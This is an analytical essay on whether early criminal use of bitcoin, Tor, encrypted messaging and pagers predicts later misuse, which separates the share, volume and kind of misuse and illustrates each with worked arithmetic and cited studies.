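# Does early criminal use of a technology predict its later misuse?

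## What is being predicted: the share, the amount or the kind of misuse

Soon after Bitcoin, the World Wide Web, anonymity networks and encrypted messaging appeared, journalists, officials or researchers said that each served mainly criminals or people whom respectable society disapproved of. All four are general technologies, meaning that each has many possible uses, lawful and unlawful, which its makers do not fix in advance. Artificial intelligence is also a general technology, and some of the companies that build it now publish early counts of its misuse. Governments may rely partly on such figures when deciding whether to restrict a technology, so it matters whether early figures predict later misuse.

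Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, attributed 46% of transactions in bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send to one another without a bank, to illegal activity. Their records ran from the currency's start in 2009 to April 2017. Recent estimates for cryptocurrency as a whole are far lower. TRM Labs, which sells tracing services to police and banks, gives a figure of 1.2% for 2025 in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026). Chainalysis, a competitor, puts it at less than 1%, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). Yet both companies also recorded more illegal money in 2025 than in any earlier year they had measured, with TRM counting $158 billion and Chainalysis at least $154 billion.

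Some of the gap between 46% and 1% arises because the two figures measure different things. Foley and colleagues counted transactions in one currency and included people they had only inferred to be offenders. TRM counts money across several currencies and leaves out addresses it has not yet linked to anyone illicit. The share and the amount can also move in opposite directions. From 2024 to 2025, TRM's estimate of the illegal share fell from 1.3% to 1.2%, while its estimate of the amount rose from $64.5 billion to $158 billion.

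The misuse share is misuse divided by all use. It means little without a stated unit, such as users, transactions, money, sites, visits or queries. Misuse volume is the total amount of misuse in a period, regardless of how much lawful use there is. The use mix is how all use of a technology divides among purposes, which for bitcoin might be speculation, shopping, sending money abroad and buying drugs. The misuse profile covers the kinds of misuse, who commits them and how much harm each does.

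If M is the volume of misuse and L is the volume of lawful use, measured in the same unit, the misuse share is M / (M + L). This share falls whenever L grows faster than M, even if M is growing too. This kind of fall is called dilution.

The share of misuse depends on whether it is measured by users, payments or money. Suppose a payment network has 100 users in its first year. Twenty buy drugs, each making eight payments of $50. The other eighty transfer savings, each making three payments of $300. The drug buyers are 20% of users, but they make 40% of the payments and account for 10% of the money.

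| Unit | Drug buyers | Lawful users | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Payments | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Money | $8,000 | $72,000 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, so a senator who wants the network closed will quote 40%, and its founder will quote 10%. Real bitcoin users behaved rather like the invented ones, in that offenders made more but smaller payments. Foley and colleagues found that offenders accounted for 46% of transactions, 26% of users and 23% of the dollar value, which is the same order as in the invented example.

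Five years later, the drug buyers have doubled to 40, the lawful users have multiplied by twenty to 1,600, and everyone pays as before. The misuse share of money has dropped from 10% to about 1.1%, even though the drug trade has doubled. If one of the 40 then switches from buying drugs to collecting ransoms from hospitals, in the same number of payments of the same size, the shares and the volume of misuse stay the same, but the kind of misuse is a good deal worse.

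### Illegal use and merely disreputable use

From here on, "misuse" means illegal use. Many early complaints were about lawful uses. Most pornography, for example, is legal for adults in many countries, and people can deplore it without thinking it should be a crime. If we count both the early web's pornography and bitcoin's drug sales as misuse, we are comparing a lawful business with a crime.

Comparing a count of all sexual material with a count of only illegal material can produce a false trend. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites an estimate for 2014 of websites reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. About 17% of them offered sexual material, and about half of that was child abuse material. A researcher who counted every sexual site would have reported 17%. If a later researcher counted only the illegal ones, the share would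 seem to have halved even if no site had changed.

The two should also be separated because arrests and seizures affect illegal trade but have little effect on lawful pornography, so there is no particular reason to expect them to rise and fall together. Company records often mix illegal and lawful content. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes illegal content from lawful content that breaks a website's rules, but notes that websites remove much allegedly illegal content under those rules. A count of removals therefore includes both kinds of content.

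The recorded amount of misuse can grow because the law forbids more or because investigators trace more of it. Payments to a company can become illegal on the day a government puts it on a sanctions list, even if the company has not changed what it does. TRM attributes $93 billion of the record sums of 2025 to sanctioned entities and jurisdictions, and says the increase came largely from new listings of big entities and from tracing more addresses to entities already listed.

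### What anyone can count

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of every transaction since the currency began. It contains no names and shows bitcoins as held at addresses, which are strings of letters and digits. One person usually controls several addresses, so analysts start by grouping those that share an owner. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, whoever made it must hold the secret keys to both. If another payment draws on B and C, all three addresses belong to the same person. Foley and colleagues preferred this rule because it tends to group too few addresses rather than too many. As a result, their counts of users tend to be too high, but their percentages are less affected.

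Next the analysts have to decide which entries are really payments. When someone spends part of the bitcoin at an address, the rest goes back to the payer at a new address, like change from a banknote, and the file lists it as another transfer. Foley and colleagues split the raw record into 815.4 million transfers from one sender to one receiver. They removed change, fees, the rewards people receive for maintaining the system, everything involving currency exchanges, and all transfers below one dollar. That left 302.8 million. The transfers below one dollar made up almost 18% of the transfers but less than 0.0001% of the value, so keeping them could have changed the share of transactions considerably and the share of money very little.

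The illicit share depends on the total used to calculate it, and there is no settled way to measure that total. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a better way of grouping addresses, which by itself cut an earlier estimate of the bitcoins moved per day by about 11.9%. Most bitcoin trading does not appear on the blockchain because, as *Temporal and Geographical Analysis of Real Economic Activities in the Bitcoin Blockchain* (2023) explains, exchanges record it only in their internal books. On other blockchains, trading programs may move the same funds repeatedly, so TRM considers total blockchain volume a poor denominator. It offers a second figure for 2025, which divides illicit receipts by the money flowing out of exchanges and similar businesses. This gives 2.7%, more than double the 1.2% calculated from total volume.

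The numerator has its own weakness, because an address counts as illicit only after somebody has linked it to a known kind of user, which may take years. Industry totals are therefore lower-bound estimates that rise as investigators identify more misuse. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* shows that Chainalysis raised its total for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. The most recent year will nearly always appear to have less misuse than it does in hindsight, which makes it hard to tell whether misuse has declined.

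Tor poses a harder problem because its designers meant it to hinder this sort of observation. It is free software that sends a person's internet traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers called relays, usually three of them. The first relay can see the user's internet address and the last can see the destination, but neither can see both. An onion service, also called a hidden service, is a website or similar service reachable only through Tor. The connection runs through six relays, three chosen by the visitor and three by the service, so neither side learns where the other is. The Tor Project, which maintains the software, explains the design with the example of a newspaper collecting anonymous tips, but a drug market can use the same arrangement.

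Even the number of Tor users has to be estimated. Tor's software regularly requests a fresh list of relays. The Tor Project counts these requests and divides by ten, a rough allowance for how long the average user stays connected, as its *Reproducible Metrics* explains. In April 2018 this method gave 2.15 million users a day. For *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues (2018) ran 16 relays, counted the distinct internet addresses that connected to some of them, added random noise to protect individuals, and scaled the result up to the whole network. They got about 8 million. For any given number of offenders, using the higher estimate instead of the lower one cuts the share of users who misuse Tor by nearly three quarters.

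Counting activity on Tor instead of people does not help much. Mani and colleagues observed that more than 90% of attempted connections to onion services failed, so connections are a bad proxy for visits. About 40% of the web destinations they recorded were on the Tor Project's own domain, largely a service that supplies data to other programs, and nobody could tell them why. Counts of sites also differ from counts of visits. Abuse sites were a minority of onion sites in the surveys that *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites, but they were the most popular when researchers measured visits.

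Researchers estimate the share of Tor use that is misuse by counting a proxy for crime. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* reports that about 6.7% of users connect to onion services on an average day in an average country, and treats those connections as likely misuse because such services are disproportionately illicit. This assumption is reasonable for users as a group, but it is a poor guide to what any one visitor is doing. A critic quoted by ScienceAlert objected that widely used, lawful sites also have onion addresses.

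End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages but leaves the people sending them more or less visible. Only the sender and the recipients hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it. Kamara and colleagues explain that the company is left mainly with reports from users and metadata, which is information about messages, such as how many an account sends and how often. *One Protocol to Rule Them All* (2023) points out that a user's report comes only after the harmful message has arrived. Some services also keep very little metadata. The messaging service Signal says it can answer a subpoena only with the dates on which an account was created and last connected. A company in this position may know how many accounts it has, but it cannot work out what fraction of their messages are criminal.

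Counts of detected crime can fall because less of the crime is being detected. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online, most of them from technology companies. It received reports of 36.2 million distinct incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million in 2024. This drop does not show that children were safer. Meta accounted for 6.9 million of it, according to IBTimes UK, which links the fall to the company's decision to encrypt messages end to end. A critic of such encryption, quoted in the NZ Herald, said it can greatly reduce companies' ability to detect and report abuse.

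A change in reporting rules can instead raise a count. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links the rise to a law enacted in 2024 that requires companies to report it. The unit of counting is also a problem here. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images that year, but only 13.9 million were unique. The rest were copies, so a count of images combines the spread of old abuse images with the appearance of new ones.

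### Three forecasts and three views

"Does early criminal use predict later misuse?" is three questions, because the early share of use that is misuse might predict the later share, the later amount of misuse, or the later kinds of misuse. Predicting one of these correctly would not imply predicting the others. A legislature considering a ban needs to know the share, because the amount of lawful use the ban would destroy depends on it. A police force deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know the amount of misuse, and a hospital deciding what to defend against needs to know the kinds.

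Testing these forecasts requires an early and a later measurement with the same unit, the same definition of misuse and comparable success at attribution. Few pairs of published figures meet that standard, so much of the historical evidence needs correcting before anyone can infer a trend from it.

People tend to take one of three views of early figures on criminal use. Some argue that early criminal use shows what a technology does better than its rivals, so misuse will remain a large share of its use. Others expect that share to fall as more people adopt the technology, because offenders happened to have strong reasons to adopt it early. Still others think the share is the wrong thing to forecast, because harm depends on the amount and kind of misuse, and both can get worse while the share shrinks.

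## The view that early criminal use shows what a technology is good for

A drug dealer who adopts a new payment method has presumably found that it does something cash and banks do not. The first of the three views generalises from such cases. Most writers whose work supports it claim only that criminals adopt new tools early. Further argument is needed to show that criminals' share of use will stay large.

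*Crime in the age of technology* (2017), a paper by Europol, the European Union's police agency, states that criminals "quickly adopt and integrate new technologies" into their methods or build new businesses around them. Its best example is bitcoin. By 2017, most darknet markets, illegal shops reached through software such as Tor, accepted only bitcoin. Almost all ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment to release them, also wanted to be paid in it.

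Marc Goodman, a former Los Angeles police officer who later worked with Interpol, has done the most to popularise the idea. "Criminals are very much early adopters of technology," he says in Brandeis University's *Next-Generation Breaking and Entering*. He named a chapter of *Future crimes* "Moore's Outlaws", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. He argues, according to Singularity Weblog's summary, that crime scales with technology but law enforcement does not. He now also calls crime groups early adopters of AI.

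Academics and lawyers have made the same claim even more broadly. Demetis writes in *Organised Crime* that whatever the innovation, "criminals will tend to be the first adopters". The lawyer Jason Weinstein says this happens with every advance in technology and that the police then have to catch up, a point he applies to bitcoin in *Why Bitcoin Is Good for Law Enforcement* (2015).

### McQuade's theory of technology-enabled crime

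In *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, the criminologist Sam McQuade explains this pattern as a competition between criminals and police that neither side can leave. Once the police understand a method, offenders who keep using it are more likely to be arrested, so the smarter ones look for a new tool. The police eventually learn to deal with that one too, and the cycle repeats.

Each new criminal method passes through three stages. It starts as "new crime", a radically new abuse of technology that may not yet be illegal and that investigators cannot explain to one another. Prosecutors had trouble even with Robert Morris, who released the first internet worm in 1988, because the law they relied on was recent. The method becomes "adaptive crime" when others copy and vary it, and finally "ordinary crime", which statutes define and police routinely record.

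McQuade calls a run of similar new crimes a technology crime wave, and proposes a formula for its magnitude:

M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

C stands for the complexity of the crimes, I for their intensity (the harm and public outrage they cause) and D for their diffusion, meaning how often and how widely they occur. R is how well the authorities recognise the new crime, and U is how well they understand it. If R and U both double while everything else stays the same, the magnitude falls to a quarter even though offenders commit as many crimes as before, so the formula does not measure how much misuse occurs. McQuade offers it as a programme for research, without estimates, and grants that deciding when new crime becomes adaptive crime would be a matter of judgment.

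The theory supports one forecast, that the early kinds of misuse should last. McQuade argues that tools tend to stay in use once people have adopted and understood them, because they keep working. But the formula leaves out lawful use, so the theory gives no basis for predicting what share of a technology's use will be misuse.

### Selection by need

Inferring a lasting share of criminal use from early adoption requires an account of who adopts a technology and why. Schneier (2017) gives the start of one in *The Quick vs. the Strong*, where he observes that "the unempowered" are generally the first to benefit from new technologies. He includes hackers, dissidents and marginalised groups in this category, as well as criminals. An NZ Herald article adds two reasons that apply to criminals in particular: the police keep closing off their old methods, and new technology is often still unregulated.

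New tools are usually awkward to use, and most people will not put up with that if they already have something that works. Someone whom banks turn away, for example, has more to gain from trying one. The first users therefore tend to be the people who most need an alternative, a pattern we can call selection by need.

Suppose three people are considering a new digital currency. A drug buyer would get $300 a year of benefit from it and $100 from the next best option, a street dealer, so switching gains him $200. A migrant sending money home would get $160 from it and $100 from a transfer company, a gain of $60. A shopper would get $290 from it and $300 from a bank card, a loss of $10. If learning and using the currency takes time and trouble worth $150 a year, only the drug buyer adopts it. If better software reduces that to $40, the migrant adopts it too. The shopper wouldn't switch even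 if it fell to zero.

Two predictions follow from this view. First, the early kinds of misuse should persist, because people will keep using the currency to buy drugs as long as the drug buyer's alternatives remain poor. Second, if most lawful people resemble the shopper, few will ever adopt the currency, and misuse will remain a large share of its use.

The second prediction depends on how many other people join later, which can't be known from early figures. If 1,000 migrants eventually join 10,000 drug buyers, drug buyers make up 91% of users, but if 100,000 migrants join, that share is 9%. The two cases look identical in the first year, before any migrants have joined. To tell them apart, a forecaster would have to study people who aren't using the technology and find out how well their current tools serve them.

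Criminals can also keep using a technology without crime becoming its main use. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, treats the car as a tool that helped offenders, and argues that the US Supreme Court let police search cars more freely than homes to restore the earlier balance between police and offenders. Criminals still use cars, but hardly anyone would call driving a mainly criminal activity.

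The mechanism itself has two weak points. First, need reveals a feature of the technology, but that feature may have many uses. A currency that works without a bank's permission suits both a drug buyer and a dissident whose account the government has frozen. Second, early users may be wrong about the advantage they have found, or may lose it later. Weinstein agrees that criminals came early to bitcoin but argues that its public record of transactions significantly helps investigators. Schneier expects large institutions to learn to use new technology more slowly but then to get more out of it, because they had more power to begin with.

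### The evidence that criminals come first

Goodman's best-known evidence comes from his own days on patrol. In a talk transcribed by Digitalcast, he recalls that the drug dealers and gang members he dealt with had pagers long before any police officer he knew. The misuse share, however, compares criminals with everyone else, not just with the police. In a 2013 CNN article, he makes the stronger claim that the dealers and gang members had beepers and mobile phones well before the general public. He may be right, but a patrol officer meets many drug dealers and has little chance to notice which salesmen or surgeons carry pagers.

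*Future Crimes* draws on a database of hundreds of real cases, according to its publisher, Penguin. These cases are good evidence that criminals use new technology in many ways, but they cannot show that criminals use it first, because a collection of crimes leaves out the lawful people who adopted the same tools and the criminals who ignored them. Demetis also argues from examples, such as traffickers who implanted microchips in their victims, and concedes that nobody has a clear idea of how much of each activity takes place on the dark web.

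Some of the anecdotes are doubtful. According to the NZ Herald article, the first commercial use of drones was carrying drugs over borders and prison walls. Yet in 2017 Europol still described drug smuggling by drone as largely a future prospect, predicting that traffickers would invest in drones as prices fell and range increased. The article also says that one of the earliest uses of Pokémon Go was by muggers, who manipulated the game to lure players down dark alleys, but the muggers needed a crowd of players to rob. Selection by need can explain why offenders would be early to adopt a tool they use among themselves, for hiding or for payment, but when they need victims on the same system, they have a reason to adopt it after the public does.

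Even if criminals tend to adopt new technologies early, they may be a small share of early users. For example, if one adult in a hundred is an offender, and 10% of offenders and 2% of everyone else adopt a new tool in its first year, a city of 100,000 adults would have 100 offenders and 1,980 other people using it. Offenders would be five times as likely as others to adopt the tool, but would make up less than 5% of its users.

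If one adult in a hundred is an offender, offenders would have to be about 35 times as likely as other people to adopt a technology to make up 26% of its users, the share that Foley and colleagues found for bitcoin. If one adult in ten is an offender, about three times as likely is enough. How much more likely offenders must be to adopt, for a given share of users, therefore depends heavily on how broadly we define them, and a definition that includes everyone who buys illegal drugs is broad.

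Some specialists reject the claim. In the Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* (2000), the criminologist van Duyne said that criminals are generally backward in their choice of techniques and that the real pioneers are the police and other state agencies. Passas, another panellist, added that even money launderers still relied mainly on smuggling cash. Levi broadly agreed but pointed out that technology can make frauds harder to detect and quicker to repeat. These are expert opinions from before bitcoin existed, so they do not settle the matter either.

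Europol's own paper contains evidence against a strong version of the claim. It reports that most of the messaging apps criminals use are popular with the general public, and that criminals take them up as the apps become more secure. It also says that criminal abuse of bitcoin grew alongside lawful use, although later research suggests that the illegal use grew first.

### Unskilled offenders and the people who equip them

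If a new technology is hard to use, its early users need skill or at least patience. But Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that most cybercriminals have little technical skill. They describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who built an imitation of a gift voucher website, bought Google adverts to put it above the real one, and took £6,000 in a week. The police and the judge both called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton consider it a routine crime that happened to end in court.

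Collier and Clayton also explain why such descriptions are so common. A company that has lost its customers' data would like people to believe that no one could have stopped the thieves. After several teenagers broke into the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, using a method that was older than they were, the company spoke of very smart criminals. A regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions. Police officers can cite an offender's brilliance to excuse a failed investigation or glorify a successful one, and security firms can cite it to sell their products. Collier and Clayton accept that some people exaggerate merely because they are ill-informed. Because police and security firms are also the source of many first-adopter stories, we should discount those stories somewhat.

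Collier and Clayton say that academics, security professionals and governments discover nearly all genuinely new types of attack. Most offenders who do direct harm are more like small businessmen, who move into a type of crime after better tools have lowered the skill it requires. Collier and Clayton also think small inconveniences matter a lot to offenders, because drug and cybercrime services on the ordinary web far outnumber those on the darknet. This is a problem for selection by need, which assumes that offenders will tolerate a clumsy tool because they have nothing better.

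Defenders of the view can reply that the average offender's skill doesn't matter, because a few capable people can equip the rest. Europol describes a mature market in "Crime-as-a-Service", where even beginners can buy what they need. A ransomware supplier, for instance, may provide the malicious software, a dashboard for following the attack and storage for the stolen files. The buyer only has to get the software into a victim's system, set the ransom, and collect and launder the money.

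Lusthaus (2024), in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, reviews two decades of research that supports this picture of specialised trades. In banking fraud, one team writes the malicious software, another infects computers with it and a third moves the money. He also cites a study in which a few ransomware groups received a dominant share of the payments. A criminal market can therefore adopt a technology quickly even if most of its members could not do so alone.

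The reply explains how unskilled people come to use new tools, but it is a weaker defence of criminals as pioneers, because most suppliers are not very inventive. Collier and Clayton found that these suppliers rarely write code from scratch, and that phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake login pages, had barely changed in 15 years.

That lack of invention supports the view's other prediction, because people who seldom change their methods will keep misusing a technology in the ways that first worked, much as McQuade expects. But some of those ways are older than the technology. Lusthaus traces the Nigerian email scams of the early 2000s, in which victims paid an advance fee for a fortune that never came, to earlier campaigns that used paper letters. The historian Tom Naylor told the Canadian panel that fraudsters and insider traders had used the telegraph for the same purposes.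 Anyone who knew about the letters could have predicted the email scams before anyone sent one.

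## The view that the criminal share falls as ordinary users arrive

Even if drug dealers are among the first people to use a new tool, they may reveal little about the people who use it ten years later. Supporters of the second view therefore expect even a high early share of misuse to fall.

### Why the first users are unusual

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) groups people by how early they take up a new idea, as innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Innovators are the first 2.5% of the population and early adopters the next 13.5%, according to JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*. The total number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and flattening when few people are left to adopt. Early measurements of misuse therefore cover only the first people to adopt a technology.

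Rogers says innovators can cope with more uncertainty than other people. They have to, because nobody they know has tried the new thing before them. The most innovative member of a group is also "very often perceived as a deviant", by which he means someone out of step with the group, not necessarily a criminal.

In one of his examples, a health worker spent two years trying to persuade the 200 families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. By local custom, only the sick drank boiled water. One woman she persuaded, Mrs B, had come from the highlands and spoke halting Spanish, and her neighbours shunned her. Mrs B could ignore the custom because she had no standing in the village to lose. An offender may be in a similar position if respectable people already think badly of him.

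But the campaign failed. Only eleven housewives, about 5% of the families, took up boiling water. Rogers partly attributes this to the health worker's choice of whom to persuade, since the other women did not see an outsider or a sickly neighbour as someone to copy. This is a problem for the second view, because unusual early users can put everyone else off. If early drug sales give a currency a reputation that keeps lawful people away, the misuse share stays high.

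The product may also change as it spreads. The University of Wisconsin Extension notes that people adapt technology to their own needs, so the majority may use something different from what the early adopters had. An early figure for the criminal share would then come from both a different group of people and a different product.

### The arithmetic of dilution

With M again standing for the volume of misuse and L for lawful use, let g_m and g_l be their yearly growth rates, so that a rate of 1 means doubling. Each year M is multiplied by 1 + g_m and L by 1 + g_l, so the ratio of misuse to lawful use, M/L, is multiplied by

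(1 + g_m) / (1 + g_l)

Dilution occurs when misuse grows at a slower rate than lawful use. Suppose a technology starts with 100 units of misuse and 100 of lawful use. If misuse doubles every year and lawful use grows fivefold, the ratio of misuse to lawful use is multiplied by 2/5 each year.

| Year | Misuse | Lawful use | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 29% |
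| 2 | 400 | 2,500 | 14% |
| 3 | 800 | 12,500 | 6% |

Misuse has grown eightfold while its share of use has dropped from 50% to about 6%. The starting share matters less over time. At the same growth rates, misuse that began at 90% of a technology's use would fall to 37% after three years and below 0.1% after ten.

Lawful use can't keep growing fivefold every year for ten years, since the S-curve implies that its growth must eventually slow. If lawful use stopped growing after the third year while misuse kept doubling, misuse would be back above half of all use by the seventh. The criminal share would also rise if misuse outgrew lawful use for another reason, such as offenders discovering a lucrative new crime.

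Lawful users can also leave, which Rogers calls discontinuance. One cause is the arrival of something better. If misuse stayed at 800 units after the third year while lawful use halved every year, the criminal share would rise from 6% to 34% in three more years.

A stronger argument for this view, which does not depend on growth rates, applies to technologies that nearly everyone ends up using. If 1% of adults are offenders and every adult adopts the tool, offenders will be 1% of its users, regardless of when they adopted it. But this limits only their share of users, not their share of calls or payments, and many technologies never reach everyone.

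### Pagers

The pager, or beeper, is a small radio receiver that alerts its owner to call someone back. By the 1980s many models displayed the number to call. In 1986 a Los Angeles prosecutor told Time magazine that beepers were "the single most common tool of the drug trade" (*Street Smart*). *Bad News Beepers* (Smith, 2023) reports that in 1988 the Washington Post published an estimate by federal narcotics agents that 90% of drug dealers used beepers.

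Schools and legislators reacted quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that a Michigan law banning students from carrying beepers took effect in July 1988 and that the Philadelphia school board voted for a similar ban in August. The following March, *Student Possession of Beepers Is Tied To Drug Trafficking in Tennessee Bill* (Schmidt, 1989) reported that dozens of school districts had bans and that Tennessee's senate had voted 27 to 6 to treat a student's unauthorised beeper as clear evidence of drug trafficking. Yet staff at several of the California high schools covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Centinela Schools to Prohibit Use of Pagers by Students* saw only one or two pagers a year.

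The Tennessee bill rested on a confusion between two percentages. The agents' 90% was the share of dealers who had pagers, but the case for the bill depended on the share of pager owners who were dealers. Education Week (1989) reported that Michael Vernetti of Telocator, the industry's trade association, put dealers at 0.1% of the pager market. His figure was probably too low. Telocator counted 11.2 million paging subscribers in 1991, according to the US communications regulator, the FCC (1993), and 0.1% of those is 11,200 people. If nine in ten dealers had pagers, the United States would have had only about 12,400 drug dealers, which is hard to believe. But even if the true number of dealers with pagers was twenty times as high, they would have been about 2% of subscribers.

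Drug dealers probably made up a larger share of paging traffic than of customers. In October 1988 Metromedia, the country's largest paging company, proposed charging $1 for each page beyond 1,000 a month, a surcharge it hoped would fall only on drug dealers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Paging Service Hopes Surcharge Gives Drug Dealers the Message*, its manager said that the heaviest lawful users might get 200 or 300 pages a month, and that only a small percentage of customers exceeded 1,000. If 1% of customers got 5,000 pages each and the rest averaged 50, that 1% would receive about half of all pages. However, a competitor's manager was not comfortable inferring crime from heavy use.

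Then prices fell and ordinary people bought pagers. By 1993 a Massachusetts paging company was selling to parents, children and older people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pagers' Sophistication Keeps Sales Growing*. About half of new subscribers were mainly personal users, according to a mid-1990s Associated Press feature that Smith quotes. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *A SPECIAL REPORT* cited an old joke that beepers were only for doctors and drug dealers, and reported that expectant mothers now used them to summon their husbands.

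The number of pager subscribers roughly tripled from 11.2 million in 1991 to 34 million at the end of 1995. The 1995 figure is an estimate from RCR Wireless' *FEWER OPERATORS CONTROL MUCH OF PAGING MARKET*, which also gives a lower one of 29 million. If 90% of drug dealers already had pagers in 1988, the rest could have added only a ninth to the number of dealers with pagers. So unless the number of dealers also roughly tripled, their share of subscribers must have fallen. *MONITORING HIGH-GROWTH PAGING PROVES A CHALLENGE FOR THE FCC* (Gregson, 1995) reports that subscriptions were growing by nearly 40% a year. At that rate, a constant number of dealers would lose more than a quarter of their share every year.

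Few people predicted this growth. Telocator, the industry's trade association, had every reason to be optimistic, but it forecast only 16.7 million subscribers for 1997, and the industry had about twice that many by the end of 1995. Anyone predicting the dealers' share would have had to predict how many parents would buy pagers.

Pagers fit the second view less neatly than they first appear to. The inventor Al Gross designed the pager for doctors in 1949, and in 1986 Time described it as "long used" by doctors, plumbers and electricians. Goodman may be right that dealers had pagers before the general public did, but they joined a large group of lawful users. Dealers were probably never a large share of subscribers nationally, although a salesman who had worked in Florida said in 1987 that nearly half of his devices went to them. The pager's reputation probably changed the most. Nobody counted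 the drug deals arranged by pager, so we do not know whether the total fell or rose.

If misuse means illegal use, the bans also created misuse, because a pupil who carried a pager so that her mother could reach her was now breaking the law. A police lieutenant counted 1,000 beeper arrests in Chicago schools in a single school year, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Forgotten War on Beepers*.

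Defenders of this view can also cite the falling criminal share of bitcoin use and the falling share of web searches that are sexual. Researchers have measured both far better than they measured the criminal share of pager use.

### Why alarm fades

According to Education Week (2006), many states dropped their bans on portable devices in schools after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School. Those shootings did not change how many drug dealers carried pagers. Alarm about a technology can therefore fade for reasons unrelated to its misuse, yet people often cite forgotten alarms as evidence that current ones will prove groundless.

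Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, gives the most combative account of such alarms. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium, especially to young people's use of it. He attributes technopanics to threat inflation, which means exaggerating a danger beyond what a disinterested analyst would accept. He suggests several reasons why panics pass, including that new fears replace old ones, that journalists lose interest, and that people get used to the technology, but he leaves it to later research to decide between them. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the label to fears about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

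The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, is more critical of her own profession. She describes a cycle that begins when the public starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians, who can gain from the worry, ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from earlier technologies. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and everyone turns to that. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Hardly anyone worries about radio dramas today, but in Orben's account people moved on from such questions without the evidence settling them.

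The history of technology panics gives the second view less support than it seems to. If people stop worrying when something newer comes along, their calm is not evidence that the share of misuse has fallen, let alone the amount. Most of the cases also involve a different kind of claim from the one about pagers. Preston believed that radio dramas were making children ill, and she may have been wrong about the cause. Police didn't need to establish a subtle causal effect to know that drug dealers used pagers, because they kept finding them in raids. It was doubtful, though, to generalize from those dealers to everyone else who owned a pager.

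Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology, and she cites David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, people depend on it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. Thierer prefers to let people learn and adapt and would regulate only as a last resort.

### An argument that sellers like

Companies with something to sell often argue that ordinary users dilute the criminal share. One example is WisdomTree's *But [insert new technology] is used by criminals*, from a firm that sells cryptocurrency investments. It quotes the historian Tom Standage's remark that spies and criminals are "invariably among the first" to exploit new means of communication, and argues that worries about crime subside as adoption grows. It also tells the story of John Tawell, who poisoned his mistress and escaped by train to London,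 where police, alerted by telegraph, arrested him. His case illustrates how criminals and police can use new technology, but it doesn't show what share of railway passengers were criminals.

The pager industry also recruited ordinary users. Motorola, which had 80% of the market, advertised pagers as a way for parents and children to keep in touch, and in 1996 it joined PepsiCo in offering young people 500,000 cheap pagers, according to Pessimists Archive. Each teenager who accepted slightly lowered the share of pager users who were dealers.

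A seller's motive is a reason to check its figures, and Telocator's 0.1% looks doubtful when checked. But the motive does not make the argument wrong. Telocator's president was probably right when he told The Christian Science Monitor in 1993 that dealers were "a very small percentage of the subscriber base", and paging companies had customer records that outsiders lacked. Those who raise alarms can also have a commercial interest. Thierer describes how Google and other companies spent years urging governments to act against Microsoft, until Microsoft began doing the same to Google.

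WisdomTree also weakens its own case by giving police and regulators much of the credit for bringing cryptocurrency crime under control. If they deserve it, the criminal share fell partly because they reduced misuse, and it might not fall in the same way for a technology that governments left alone. The firm also claims that authorities progressively deal with each kind of crime as its harm becomes too great to ignore. That prediction is about the amount of crime, so a falling share cannot support it, and the illegal sums that tracing companies recorded in cryptocurrency reached a new high in 2025.

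## The view that the share is the wrong thing to forecast

Supporters of the third view want to forecast how many harmful acts there will be and how much damage each will do, because misuse harms its victims regardless of what everyone else does with the technology. For example, a hospital that has to pay a ransom in bitcoin is no better off if millions of other people hold bitcoin as savings.

The usual definition of risk supports this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI, defines risk as a harm's probability combined with its severity, and the amount of lawful use is not part of that definition.

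### Multiplying out the harm

If N is the number of uses in a period, s is the misuse share of those uses and h is the average harm per misuse, then

expected harm = N × s × h

Suppose a new technology has one million uses in its first year and one billion in its tenth. Over the same period its misuse share drops from 40% to 0.1%, but offenders move on to more damaging crimes.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
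|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Misuse share | 40% | 0.1% |
| Acts of misuse | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Average harm | $50 | $1,000 |
| Total harm | $20 million | $1 billion |

The share has fallen to 1/400 of its early level, but the harm has risen fiftyfold because there are two and a half times as many acts of misuse and each does twenty times as much damage. For the harm to have stayed at $20 million, the share would have had to fall to 0.002% of uses.

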